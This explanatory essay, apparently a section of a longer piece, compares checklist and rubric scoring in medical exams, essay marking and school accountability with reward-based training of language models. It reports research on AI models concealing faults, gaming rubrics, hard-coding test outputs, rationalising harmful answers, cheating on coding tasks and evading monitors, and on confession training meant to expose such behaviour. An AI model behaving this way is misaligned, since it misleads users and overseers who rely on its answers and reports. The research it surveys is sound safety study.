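He and colleagues also tested the model as an assistant with a reason to hide bad news, such as a fault in a product. Outright lies fell from 47% of conversations after the imitation stage to 31% after 240 updates, but concealment and evasion rose from 27% to 45%. Truthful replies stayed at about a quarter. A vague answer can seem tactful because it spares the customer an unpleasant moment, but the customer still buys the faulty product.

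### Mathematics, code and tact

None of these experiments trained a model on mathematics or code and then measured its tact, so they provide no direct evidence that such training degrades it. Wang and colleagues did the reverse, training models on simulated feelings and then testing them on mathematics and coding. Their best model's score fell only from 77.8% to 76.6% on a mathematics test and rose from 26.7% to 28.0% on a coding test. These results are weak evidence of what training on mathematics would do to empathy.

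There is some indirect evidence that empathy can decline when a model is trained for something else. Huang and colleagues found a small loss of emotional intelligence after training on instruction-following rubrics. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, training on the original conversations, with their tone unchanged, lowered all three models' empathy scores on the mental-health questions. The largest drop was from 3.95 to 3.04. But neither experiment rewarded correct answers or working code, and the second trained models only by imitation, without any reward.

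Comparing finished models also doesn't show whether reasoning training improves tact, harms it or has no effect, because the models differ in many other ways. On the simulated users in *RLVER*, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 62.7, well below GPT-4o's 79.9, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, had the highest score of all.

A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on mathematics and code and leave another copy unchanged. People would describe a real difficulty they faced and compare the two copies' replies without knowing which was which. They would have to be the judges themselves, as patients sometimes rate a doctor's manner. They would compare the replies that day and again a month later, when some would know whether the comforting answer had been true. Ratings that take a month would be useless as a reward during training, but an experiment would need only one set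 of them.

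## Checklists in medical examinations and essay marking

Medical schools usually use the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), which dates from the 1970s, to score how candidates talk to patients. Candidates move through a series of short stations. At a typical station, according to Wood (2011), the candidate has five to ten minutes to take a patient's history, examine the patient, manage a problem or carry out a procedure. An actor usually plays the patient from a script, so every candidate meets nearly the same case. An examiner, often a doctor, scores the performance, though in some OSCEs the actor does this.

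In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), the examiner may use a checklist, a global rating or both. A checklist has perhaps 20 items, such as "asks about allergies", and the examiner ticks each one that the candidate does. A global rating is a judgement of the whole performance, for example on a scale from 1 to 5. Many examiners fill in both for the same candidate, so OSCEs provide decades of evidence about what a checklist misses.

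### Why experienced doctors lost marks

*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared 14 clerks (medical students on clinical placements), 14 residents (doctors in postgraduate training) and 14 practising family physicians. Each conducted two 15-minute interviews with actors playing psychiatric patients. The family physicians got the highest global ratings and the lowest checklist scores.

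*Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* (Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues, 2014) offers a likely explanation. A checklist records only whether something happened, so it favours thorough novices over experts, who are often less thorough but highly accurate.

Suppose an actor plays a patient who has felt low for six weeks, either from depression or from an underactive thyroid. Five of the 20 questions on the checklist help to distinguish the two. A clerk follows a memorised routine and asks 16 questions from the checklist, including three of those five. A family physician notices that the patient is wearing a thick jumper on a warm day, and asks nine, including all five. The clerk scores 80% on the full checklist and 60% on the five useful questions, while the physician scores 45% and 100%.

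The experiment doesn't prove that this is what happened. Some of the physicians may have skipped questions they should have asked. An examiner can also see that a candidate is middle-aged and at ease, and may give a higher global rating for that.

Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, tested checklists that kept only the useful items. Four clinicians went through checklists of about 20 items for six cases and picked the items that separated the competing diagnoses. The researchers scored 155 final-year students with both the full and the short lists. The actors recorded candidates' actions more accurately with the short lists (0.84 compared with 0.75, where 1 is perfect), and the items were better at separating strong students from weak ones. A measure of how far the scores would generalise beyond that examination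 rose only from 0.50 to 0.53. All the candidates were students, so the study does not show whether experienced physicians would outscore them on the short lists.

### When checklists track experience

Later evidence is more favourable to checklists. In 2019 Wood and Pugh pointed out that the "doctrine" that checklists can't detect growing expertise rested mainly on two psychiatry stations. They analysed 27 stations from three sittings of an examination for residents in their first to fourth years of internal medicine. At 13 stations, checklist scores and global ratings rose equally with training. Only one station showed a rise in ratings but not in checklist scores. The other 13 fitted neither pattern.

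However, these candidates were all still in training. The lowest checklist scores in Hodges and colleagues' experiment came from doctors who had finished training and had had years to stop asking routine questions. Checklist scores could easily rise during training and fall afterwards.

How well a checklist works also depends on the task. *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) pooled 45 studies of simulated clinical tasks, with 1,819 trainees. Checklist scores and global ratings had a correlation of 0.76, so they shared about 58% of their variation. Both usually separated levels of training about equally well, and when one did better, it was typically the global rating. In 39 of the studies, though, the same person filled in both forms, so one score may have influenced the other. Nearly all the studies also tested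 technical skills such as surgery, endoscopy and resuscitation, where leaving out a step is usually a mistake, whereas someone interviewing a patient may leave out a question because an earlier answer made it pointless.

Checklist items can measure how well a candidate did something as well as whether they did it. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, Nielsen, Gotzsche and Eika (2013) had 45 doctors scan the same healthy man's heart. An expert who didn't know who had made each scan graded several features of every image from 1 to 5, with a maximum total of 440. The median total rose with experience, from 110 for newly trained interns to 264 for residents and 307 for consultants. National guidelines specified which images to record, so nobody could show skill by leaving some out.

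The choice of raters explains some of the remaining disagreement. In Ilgen and colleagues' review, raters agreed well with one another using either method (0.81 for checklists and 0.78 for global ratings, where 1 is perfect). Dankbaar and colleagues found much less agreement when eight raters watched videos of 22 Dutch residents handling an emergency. Agreement was 0.50 for a global rating and 0.30 for whether the critical actions on a checklist were correct. The raters came from surgery, anaesthesia, internal medicine and emergency medicine, and told the researchers they disagreed about which items were relevant.

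The figure for the checklist may also be low because there were few real differences between the residents for raters to agree about. The residents were all at a similar stage, and in the live examination they had met well over 90% of the items on these two cases. Many of the studies that Ilgen and colleagues reviewed deliberately mixed beginners with experts, who are easy to tell apart.

### Objectivity and objectification

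In *Pitfalls in the pursuit of objectivity*, Van der Vleuten, Norman and de Graaff (1991) distinguish two meanings of "objective". Objectivity is the goal of giving marks that are free of the examiner's subjective influence. Objectification is a set of techniques for reducing measurement error, such as replacing an overall impression with a checklist. They reviewed studies comparing objectified methods with more subjective ones and found that objectified methods are not inherently more reliable, where reliability is how consistent marks would be across examiners or cases.

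*The Risks of Thoroughness*, a conference paper on a small OSCE, supports this and avoids the problem of one person filling in both forms. Examiners used detailed checklists for 39 students and a single global rating per station for 57 others. Agreement between raters and consistency across stations were the same for both groups.

A checklist may fail to deliver objectivity partly because it moves some of the subjective judgement to an earlier meeting, where a panel chooses the items and their weights. Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020), in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, measured how much the weights matter in a final-year examination at Leeds with about 260 candidates. Many of its checklist items already group several actions together, and experts decide how much each item is worth. The researchers kept the examiners' original marks but replaced the experts' weights with simple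 ones. This changed the result for eight candidates. Five met the standard only with the simple weights, and three only with the experts' weights. These eight were 3% of all candidates but, by the researchers' estimate, about 30% of those near the pass mark.

The pass mark in this examination also comes from holistic judgement. Besides completing the checklist, examiners give each performance an overall grade from "fail" to "excellent pass". The school fits a line relating checklist scores to these grades, and the pass mark at each station is the score on that line for a "borderline" grade.

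Van der Vleuten and colleagues also warn that objectified methods can harm students' study habits and lead examiners to test trivial content. The harm to study habits would come from preparing for the checklist, but most of the evidence here concerns measurement. The family physicians, for example, scored badly on a checklist that had played no part in their training. To find out whether checklists make doctors worse, researchers could prepare one group of students for checklists and another for global ratings, then compare how both groups treat patients.

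### How many cases and how many raters

A single examiner's impression of a single interview is a poor guide to a doctor's ability, but an average of many impressions can be a good one. A simple model shows why. Let A be the part of the variation in marks that comes from candidates' general ability, C the part that comes from how well each candidate happens to suit the case, and E the part that comes from the examiner. With s stations and r examiners at each, all of them different people, the reliability of the average mark is

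A / (A + C/s + E/(sr))

Suppose A is 0.2, C is 0.6 and E is 0.2.

| Stations | Examiners at each | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.80 |

Four examiners at one station improve reliability much less than one examiner at each of four stations, because extra examiners don't reduce the effect of which case a candidate happens to get. The invented figures are realistic in this respect. Dankbaar and colleagues report that the correlation between a candidate's performances on different cases rarely exceeds 0.1 to 0.3, and that this variation matters more than disagreement between raters. The Leeds examination therefore uses 13 stations and about 500 examiners, and candidates who don't meet the standard take another 12 stations.

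The only way to make the score for a single performance more reliable is to add raters. Dankbaar and colleagues calculated how many raters their emergency course would need for a reliability of 0.8. The global rating needed four, while the checklist needed five for the timeliness of actions and 13 for their correctness. A short communication scale, which included how effectively the doctor communicated with the patient, also needed 13. This scale is the part of the assessment closest to tact, and a single rater's score on it is weak evidence.

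Pooling on this scale would be hard to build into language model training. If GRPO produced eight answers to a prompt and 13 people rated each one, a single prompt would need 104 ratings. A developer could use judge models instead, but averaging their ratings wouldn't remove a bias they all share.

*The Power of Subjectivity in the Assessment of Medical Trainees* (2019) argues that experts watching a trainee at work often disagree for good reasons, and that medical schools should make their judgement the core of assessment instead of trying to remove it. For example, a surgeon and a psychiatrist may each notice something the other misses. Averaging their scores would then hide useful information, and the trainee would learn more from reading both sets of comments.

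### Essays that are more than the sum of their criteria

Teachers who mark essays by overall impression can disagree widely. In 1961 Diederich and colleagues had 53 people from several professions grade 300 texts without criteria, and every text received at least five different grades. Since the mid-1990s universities have moved steadily towards rubrics, which students see before they start writing. Sadler (2009) argues in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* that rubrics make marking less accurate in a way that choosing better criteria can't fix.

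Sadler's first reason is that any list is only a small sample of the possible criteria. Published rubrics for written work commonly have 6 to 12. Sadler had earlier collected more than 50 from such lists, and could have added more. Sometimes the criterion that matters most occurs to the marker only while reading a particular essay. A teacher who has promised to use only the published criteria must then either ignore it or break the promise.

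Sadler also objects to adding up the scores. Addition lets polish make up for hardly addressing the question, and it leaves out how qualities work together. Six criteria form 15 pairs, and an essay might succeed because of any one of them. When the total seems wrong, Sadler says, markers often adjust the scores on individual criteria until it matches the grade they already believe the essay deserves.

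Sadler proposes that a list of criteria is complete only if nobody can find or create an outstanding work that falls short on one of them, or a mediocre work that is strong on all of them. Training a model on a rubric is in effect a search for mediocre works that meet every criterion, and the models trained on medical rubrics came fairly close to finding some. Sadler exempts work whose quality consists entirely of measurable properties, such as a solution method that only has to be correct, efficient and robust.

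His evidence is mostly conversations with academics, and he accepts that marking by overall impression also has serious faults. Markers tire, carry an impression over from the previous essay, and favour students they like. There is also no independent measure of an essay's quality to show which method is more accurate.

Direct comparisons show less difference between holistic and criterion-by-criterion marking than Sadler's argument might suggest. Chamberlain, Francis and Herrick (2026), in *Assessor experience, not rubric type, determines grading reliability in biosciences coursework*, found no significant difference between the two kinds of score for the same essays. Experienced markers came closer to the final grade than inexperienced ones, whichever kind of guidance they used. However, each marker gave both scores to every essay, so they could have made the two match, as Sadler describes.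 In *Testing teacher judgments comprehensively* (2025), 315 trainee teachers made 6,300 judgements of texts and ranked the texts with medium to strong accuracy by both methods. Sadler's argument is strongest for the rare brilliant essay that fits no list of criteria, and an average over ordinary essays would reveal little about such a case.

Rubrics have a better record as an aid to learning. *Effects of rubrics on academic performance, self-regulated learning, and self-efficacy* (Panadero, Jonsson and colleagues, 2023) combined 21 studies and found that students who used rubrics did better by 0.45 standard deviations, which would lift an average student above about two thirds of those without a rubric. *Using rubrics for formative purposes* (Jonsson, Panadero and colleagues, 2025) examined 15 of the better experiments to see why the effect varied so much. In the successful ones, teachers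 generally explained what the criteria meant and how to use them, and students revised their work after feedback or self-assessment.

One failure resembles the trouble with medical rubrics. Bohlin gave fourth-grade pupils a rubric for science questions, such as whether sugar dissolves faster as cubes or as loose crystals. Its criteria were science words, plenty of detail, and a complete answer that made sense, but it included no guidance on the science itself. Pupils who used it did no better than the others.

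Critics such as Torrance fear that explicit criteria teach students to follow a list instead of thinking for themselves. Jonsson and colleagues reply that the critics rely mainly on anecdote and personal experience. But students in these experiments have little opportunity to exploit the rubric. A pupil usually revises an essay a few times at most, often for a teacher who would notice if it got worse, while a model in training may write thousands of answers for a judge that scores only what is on the list.

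## High-stakes school tests and later life

A school whose reputation and jobs depend on test results has years to learn what raises them, while a pupil revising an essay has little opportunity to exploit a rubric. Since the 1980s, American states have increasingly attached such consequences to test scores. Researchers have compared those scores with results on other tests, measured how schools moved time between subjects, and followed pupils into their working lives.

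### Score inflation in Kentucky

Researchers call it score inflation when test scores rise faster than pupils' command of the subject. In the early 1990s Kentucky tried to avoid this with a better test, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS), which included performance tasks, in which pupils produce something instead of picking an option. The state rewarded or punished schools largely according to how their scores changed.

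Koretz and Barron (1998), in *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, checked gains on the state's test, KIRIS, against two tests that the state did not use to judge schools. These were the ACT, a college admissions test, and the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). NAEP tests a sample of pupils and doesn't report results for individual schools or teachers, so a teacher gains nothing by preparing a class for it. KIRIS scores had risen a lot in every row of this table.

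| Pupils and subject | Other test | Gain on the other test |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth grade, reading | NAEP | None |
| Fourth and eighth grades, mathematics | NAEP | About a quarter of the KIRIS gain |
| High school, reading and mathematics | ACT | None |
| High school, science | ACT | A fifth of the KIRIS gain |

Between 1992 and 1994, the reading scores of Kentucky's fourth-graders rose on KIRIS but slipped slightly on NAEP. Much better readers should have done better on any sound reading test, so the students may have mainly practised KIRIS-style questions. Koretz told Education Week (2008) that the state gains were "bogus". Even the quarter of the mathematics gain that also appeared on NAEP may not be due to KIRIS, because other states made similar NAEP gains over the same period.

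Two tests never cover exactly the same material, so some of the gap could reflect real learning that NAEP didn't measure. For this reason, Neal (2013) warns in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives* that diverging scores do not definitively prove inflation. Unmeasured learning is a weaker explanation than usual in this case, because Kentucky designed KIRIS partly to follow NAEP's frameworks.

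Koretz and Barron also compared scores on new KIRIS questions with scores on questions reused from earlier years. A class that has learned fractions should do about as well on a new question as on an old one of equal difficulty, while a class that has practised last year's paper will do better on the old one. Schools with large gains tended to have an unusually wide gap between their scores on reused and new questions. Koretz and Barron considered this evidence more ambiguous than the comparison with other tests, but Kentucky's teachers also attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills. Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) reported the teachers' views in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, which was based on a survey.

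Kentucky's average NAEP reading score later rose from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998, while KIRIS was still in use. But the share of pupils excluded from NAEP, mostly because of disabilities, also rose, from 3.9% to 8.9%. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that the gain held up when Lauress Wise used the excluded pupils' KIRIS results to estimate how they would have done. So reading may really have improved after the first, inflated rise. Even a test without stakes for schools, such as NAEP, can mislead if the group of pupils taking it changes.

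*Source of Lake Wobegon* argues that the evidence that high stakes cause score inflation is weak, and points instead to lax test security and cheating. It mainly criticises a 1991 experiment in an unnamed district, early records from a federal programme and some reports from the 1980s. The Kentucky comparison can't show which explanation is right, because leaked questions would also raise KIRIS scores without changing NAEP scores.

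More recent score inflation looks modest. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared 750 two-year changes in state test scores from 2009 to 2024 with the matching changes on NAEP. State scores rose about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores every two years. Earlier estimates were 0.08, both for four states in the 1990s and 26 states between 2003 and 2005. After adjustment for measurement error, the two sets of changes correlated at 0.74 to 0.83, so states with larger gains on their own tests usually gained more on NAEP too. Some of the remaining gap between state and NAEP gains may come from differences in test content.

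### Why good tests invite coaching

Kentucky's experience suggests that a better test isn't enough. Koretz argued in Education Week (2008) that even on a test with exactly the right content, scores will inflate if teachers drop other material that matters, and that predictability makes this possible. Teachers can't coach a class for a test without knowing something about the questions.

Neal explains why test makers keep their questions predictable. If every question were new and this year's fifth-graders scored higher than last year's, nobody could tell whether the pupils were better or the questions easier. Test makers therefore repeat some questions, often 20% or more of the previous year's test, or try new ones on pupils beforehand. They choose repeated questions that represent the whole test, which makes last year's test excellent practice material. They also prefer formats that have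 worked well in trials, so even the new questions look familiar.

Neal proposes using two tests. One would carry no stakes and would repeat questions so that it could track achievement from year to year. The other would determine rewards for teachers, and would use new questions and formats that are hard to predict. It couldn't measure progress over time, but it would only have to rank pupils who took the same test.

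In rubric training, the three-model panel scored medical answers without affecting the reward, so it served the same purpose as Neal's first test. The training verifier served the purpose of the second test, but it used a fixed rubric for each question, and the model had thousands of chances to learn what the verifier accepted.

### Time moved from untested subjects

The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 (NCLB) spread test-based accountability to every state. States had to test pupils in reading and mathematics every year, publish the results and impose sanctions on schools that fell short. Teachers have limited time, so their situation under NCLB was close to the one in Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model.

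The Center on Education Policy (CEP) asked a nationally representative sample of school districts how teaching time in their elementary schools had changed since the law took effect.

| Subject or period | Average change, minutes a week | Districts reporting the change |
|---|---|---|
| English language arts | +141 | 58% |
| Mathematics | +89 | 45% |
| Social studies | −76 | 36% |
| Science | −75 | 28% |
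| Art and music | −57 | 16% |
| Recess | −50 | 20% |
| Physical education | −40 | 9% |

The averages cover only districts that made the change in question. About a third of districts cut social studies, by an average of 76 minutes a week, which works out at about 27 minutes a week across all districts. That is noticeable but far from abandoning the subject. The survey alone can't show that the law caused the cuts, but Dee and Jacob (2010) do attribute to the law a shift away from social studies and science, mainly toward reading.

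Pupils can sometimes learn as much of a subject when schools spend less time on it. *Under Pressure*, by Reback, Rockoff and Schwartz, compared very similar schools that faced different risks of failing because each state set its own rules. Pressure made teachers feel less secure in their jobs and shifted time toward specialist teachers in the tested subjects. But its effects on achievement in reading, mathematics and science, and on pupils' enjoyment of learning, were positive or neutral. Perhaps better reading helped pupils with science, even though the two subjects competed for time.

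Dee and Jacob also found that teachers reported better pupil behaviour under the law, on an index that included attendance, punctuality and intellectual interest. Critics had expected testing to damage these qualities, among others. Neither result covers everything a school might neglect, but both are evidence against a general decline in what the tests left out.

The National Research Council reviewed several decades of incentives for pupils, teachers and schools and found that they did not reliably raise achievement, although incentives for whole schools, such as those in NCLB, had some of the larger effects (*Current test-based incentive programs have not consistently raised*, 2011).

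### What test scores miss about teachers

In *What Do Test Scores Miss?* (2018), the economist Kirabo Jackson measured teachers' effects on qualities that tests don't capture. The data cover about 574,000 ninth-graders in 872 North Carolina high schools between 2005 and 2012, according to Education Next's *The Full Measure of a Teacher*.

Jackson rated teachers in two ways. The usual rating, called value-added, predicts each pupil's test score from earlier scores and background, and is positive if a teacher's pupils do better than predicted on average. The other used an index of pupils' behaviour, made up of absences, suspensions, course grades and whether they moved up to tenth grade on time. A teacher whose pupils score as predicted but miss fewer days than expected would be average on the first rating and good on the second.

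The two ratings were only weakly correlated. If the correlation were 0.2, a figure invented for illustration, and both ratings followed a bell curve, about 28% of the teachers in the top fifth for behaviour would also be in the top fifth for test scores, compared with 20% if the ratings were unrelated. A district that gave bonuses to the top fifth by test scores would pass over nearly three quarters of the teachers who were best at improving behaviour.

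Teachers' effects on pupils' behaviour predicted larger effects on high-school completion than their effects on test scores did. Jackson reported in a 2016 working paper that the two measures together predicted more than twice as much of the variation in teachers' longer-run effects as test scores alone.

Jackson's result shows that test scores don't fully measure teachers' effects on pupils, but not that teachers neglect behaviour when evaluators look only at scores. If a district simply replaced the teachers with the lowest test-score ratings, its teachers' average effect on behaviour would hardly change, because teachers' ratings on test scores and on behaviour are so weakly related. Behaviour would suffer only if teachers responded to the policy, for instance by setting practice questions in the time they used to give a frequently absent pupil.

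Rose, Schellenberg and Shem-Tov (2021), in *The Effects of Teacher Quality*, linked North Carolina's school records to arrest and court records and found a similar pattern for arrests. Teachers' effects on test scores were unrelated to whether their pupils were later arrested, while teachers who reduced suspensions and improved attendance also reduced arrests. Test-score effects still had some value, since they were correlated with effects on college attendance. Both studies use North Carolina schools, so they don't show whether the pattern holds elsewhere.

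Behaviour could be added to teachers' ratings, but Kappan's *Measuring the quality of the teacher workforce* cautions that these measures are arguably too imprecise for high-stakes decisions. They would also be easy to manipulate, because teachers give the course grades themselves and schools decide whom to suspend. A behaviour index that predicts later schooling well can become much less informative once teachers' pay depends on it.

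### Two kinds of pressure in Texas

The strongest evidence that testing can help pupils in the long run comes from Texas, whose system became the model for NCLB. *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, 2016) followed 887,713 pupils who started high school between 1995 and 1999. Texas rated each school by the share of tenth-graders who passed exams in reading, writing and mathematics. The lowest pass rate for any large enough group of pupils set the rating, and in over 90% of cases that rate was in mathematics.

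In 1995 a school needed a pass rate of 25% to avoid being labelled "Low-Performing", which could lead to the principal losing their job. The required rate then rose by five points a year, to 50% in 2000. A school where about 35% of pupils were likely to pass was safe in 1995 but had a roughly even chance of getting the bad label in 1997. Deming and colleagues compared year groups at risk of the label with safe year groups at the same school, allowing for pupils' earlier scores and background. They did the same for schools close to the pass rate required for a good label, "Recognized". That rate rose from 70% to 80%.

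The effects were concentrated among pupils who had failed an exam in eighth grade.

| Outcome for these pupils | Pressure to avoid "Low-Performing" | Pressure to reach "Recognized" |
|---|---|---|
| Passed tenth-grade mathematics on time | +4.7 points | −0.4 points |
| Attended a four-year college | +1.9 points | −1.8 points |
| Earned a bachelor's degree | +1.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Annual earnings at age 25 | +$298 | −$748 |

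All of these differences are statistically significant except the −0.4. They are also large for this group, where only 10% attended a four-year college and 5% earned a degree. The average member earned about $14,000 a year at 25, so the loss from the second kind of pressure was about 5% of income.

The test's mathematics was at about eighth-grade level, the state published the questions after each exam, and one analysis found that the content got easier between 1995 and 1998. Scores were probably inflated, but the pressure to raise them improved some pupils' lives.

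Deming and colleagues argue that schools took the easiest route to a better rating, and that this route differed between schools. Pupils in special education could take the exam, but their results didn't count towards the rating. A school could therefore raise its pass rate by teaching more pupils to pass or by moving pupils who were likely to fail into special education.

When the bar is low, a school can reach it with fewer extra passes than exemptions, which favours honest teaching. Schools at risk of the bad label had 212 pupils in a year group on average. If 74 of them would pass and the bar is 40%, the school needs 11 more passes or 27 exemptions. Schools near the good label had 114 pupils on average. If 88 would pass and the bar is 80%, the school needs four more passes or four exemptions. It is also far easier to find four pupils to reclassify than 27.

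The schools' behaviour fits this explanation. In schools close to earning the good label, low-scoring pupils became 2.4 percentage points more likely to enter special education, more than double the usual rate, and took fewer mathematics courses. In schools trying to avoid the bad label, low-scoring pupils took more mathematics, including courses well beyond the level of the exam, and there was some evidence of extra remedial teaching. When Deming and colleagues adjusted for special-education status, the harm from pressure to earn the good label disappeared. Adjusting for mathematics courses removed nearly all of the effect that pressure to avoid the bad one had on degrees and earnings.

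Such adjustments suggest a mechanism but can't prove it, because pupils who enter special education or take more mathematics may differ in other ways. The two groups of schools also differed in much more than the standard they faced. In the first group, 44% of pupils were poor, compared with 16% in the second. Because every school in the study was under the same system, the results show the effect of extra pressure, but not whether Texas pupils were better off with the tests than without them.

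### How far schools resemble models

The Texas results fit the logic of reinforcement learning. A reward can improve an unchecked quality if the easiest way to earn it also builds that quality, as extra mathematics teaching did. A more demanding target doesn't guarantee this, and in Texas the higher bar made exempting students relatively more attractive.

In both schools and AI training, evidence that a measure is valid also becomes outdated once someone starts optimising for that measure. *Educational Measurement* (2026), a reference handbook, stresses that validity evidence gathered when a test had low stakes is not enough to justify using the test for accountability. Similarly, a judge model that agrees with experts on ordinary answers may be a poor guide to answers from a model trained to score well with it. The weak verifier in the medical experiments became less reliable in this way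 as training went on.

Many teachers, however, would go on encouraging curiosity without any reward for it, which may be why pupils' enjoyment of learning didn't fall under NCLB. The nearest equivalent to this motivation in a model is whatever it absorbed in earlier training, but the reward acts directly on that too. A bonus scheme may weaken a teacher's commitment or drive the teacher out of the profession, but it doesn't adjust the teacher's values after every lesson. A model may also get thousands of scores in a day, while a school gets one set of results a year. During training, a model could therefore learn to exploit its scoring faster than schools do and lose good habits more thoroughly.

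Pupils also differ from model outputs because they live with the consequences of how their school earns its rating. A pupil who has spent a year on practice papers can still learn from parents, books or next year's teacher, but a bad habit that training rewards in a model becomes part of the product.

A school can raise its results by exempting its weakest pupils, and a model that can abstain may do something similar. If developers judge it only by the share of attempted questions it gets right, it can raise that share by declining the hard ones. Excluding pupils has no exact counterpart in GRPO, because the verifier scores every answer and the model can't remove a difficult prompt. But developers can leave out requests that no verifier can handle, and the training score then doesn't measure how the model deals with them.

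To keep the same kind of selection from distorting their own results, Deming and colleagues counted every pupil at the first high school that enrolled them, even if the school later held the pupil back or exempted them, or the pupil moved to another school. A developer could similarly draw a random sample of users' requests before training, then count all of them in the evaluation, including those that the model declines and those that the training set left out.

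## Supervising without a checklist: written principles, self-reports and assisted judges

Developers who train a model only on requests that a verifier can handle still want it to answer other requests well. They could train the model on general principles, reward it for reporting honestly on its own work, or show judges critiques and opposing arguments before they rate a whole answer. None of these methods needs a list of criteria, but each relies at some point on an unverified judgement.

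### Principles and the model that interprets them

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution describing the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) generally favours good judgement over strict rules, but it acknowledges that rules make behaviour more predictable, violations easier to identify and models harder to manipulate. Rules also don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them. The constitution therefore keeps a few absolute prohibitions for cases where a mistake would be very harmful.

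Askell and colleagues give two reasons for relying on judgement elsewhere. First, they think Claude is capable enough to be trusted like an experienced professional, without "rigid checklists". Second, they argue that training on a narrow rule can teach a model a broad lesson. If a model learns to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when that doesn't serve the person, it may learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person's needs. The medical rubrics described earlier rewarded something similar, since the trained model learned to add disclaimers more than anything else. Nobody tested whether that model had also become more self-protective in general.

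Anthropic uses the constitution in training largely through data that Claude writes. Anthropic says this data includes texts that help a model understand the constitution, conversations where it might apply, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses. A model can learn by imitating the responses, and the rankings can replace human preferences. Fortune (2026) adds that the model critiques and revises its own responses during training.

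The rankings still depend on judgements that nobody has confirmed. Anthropic wants Claude to balance honesty with compassion, but when a model ranks two replies to the owner of the failing café, no answer key shows which balance is right. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that a model will use its training data to interpret a vague principle such as "good for humanity", and so may favour views that are common in that data. Much of the meaning of a constitution's wording therefore comes from the model's earlier training, even though people choose the words.

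The same is true of a version with no judge. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), a frozen copy of the model is given a short constitution and acts as the teacher. The student isn't given the constitution, but is trained to assign its own wording about the same probability as the teacher does.

### Does the training carry over?

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested constitution training on gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. The test is only partly independent of Anthropic, where Roger works. Their constitutions had five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six particular cheeses. The model did not favour America or those cheeses before training, so it was easy to see whether it had learned those two rules.

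Training had three stages. The model first learned from synthetic documents that described the rules in various settings. It then answered questions with the constitution in view. The answers and reasoning that fitted the rules became training data, with the constitution removed. Finally, the model went through 60 steps of GRPO, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging each answer against the constitution.

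The trained models almost always chose the listed cheeses and American companies. Results were mixed in situations further from the training. The models were less likely to exploit a crude scoring method, such as one that grades a thank-you note by counting words like "grateful", but they cheated on impossible coding tasks about as often as before. Lying on factual questions fell during the first two stages, then returned almost to its original level after GRPO. Two of the three trained models did somewhat worse than the original on a test of harmful actions by AI agents.

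Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded the models for breaking the rules. In one experiment, the reward favoured answering harmful requests disguised in a particular way. After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of new disguised requests, up from 8%, while the constitution-trained models did so for 60%. After 120 steps, the rates were about the same. When the researchers kept rewarding the constitution-trained models for following the constitution on some of the other prompts, their rate still reached 65%. A model whose constitution had no rule against harm resisted about as well, so that rule didn't cause the delay.

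The constitution had a clearer effect on how the models reasoned. The constitution-trained models had learned their rules, but they produced an argument that the rules didn't cover the request before 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model. In a second experiment, which rewarded cheating on coding tasks, the constitution-trained models also learned to cheat, and monitoring models caught fewer of their cheats.

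Explaining the rules made little difference. One constitution gave no reasons, one said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other rules from America's interests. This is weak evidence against Anthropic's view that explained principles generalise better, because America's lead in AI is an odd reason to be honest. Khursheed and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which explaining the values behind rules made a model less likely to reinterpret the rules as an excuse. The research they review is also divided on whether the effects of constitution training survive later training. They lasted in some experiments, but in another a small share of conflicting examples erased them.

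### Rewarding the confession separately

In December 2025 OpenAI researchers proposed having a model report on its own answer. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the model answers a request and then writes a separate confession, which is rewarded for honesty regardless of how well the model did the task.

Suppose a model can't repair a program, so it writes code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. The tests pass and the answer earns a reward of 1. If one judge scored the answer and the confession together, the model would probably earn less by admitting the trick. With separate rewards, the answer keeps its 1 and an honest confession earns an additional reward.

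This removes a reason to hide the trick, but the model still has a reason to use it. If a developer lowered the reward for an answer whenever the model confessed, the model would again have a reason to hide the trick. The method is therefore better suited to finding bad behaviour than to preventing it, at least during the same training run.

The confession reward also depends on a grader who can recognise an honest report. Let a be the chance that the grader accepts a true admission and b the chance that the grader accepts a false denial. If acceptance earns 1, admitting the fault earns

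a − b

more on average than denying it. For the rigged program, a grader who reads the code might accept 95% of true admissions and 10% of false denials, so honesty is worth 0.85. Now suppose the model has written up a research result and made a small gain sound important. The grader might accept an admission of this 60% of the time and a denial 55% of the time. Honesty is then worth only 0.05, and it would be worth less than nothing if the grader slightly preferred confident reports. These figures are invented, but they show why the method is weakest for the qualities that are hardest to check.

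*Split Personality Training* reports that OpenAI's confessions rarely failed to reveal misbehaviour. Researchers can count such failures only where they have another way to establish what the model did. But there is some evidence that honesty learned on checkable questions spreads. Models trained with another method, Self-Report Fine-Tuning, to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also admitted to hidden objectives.

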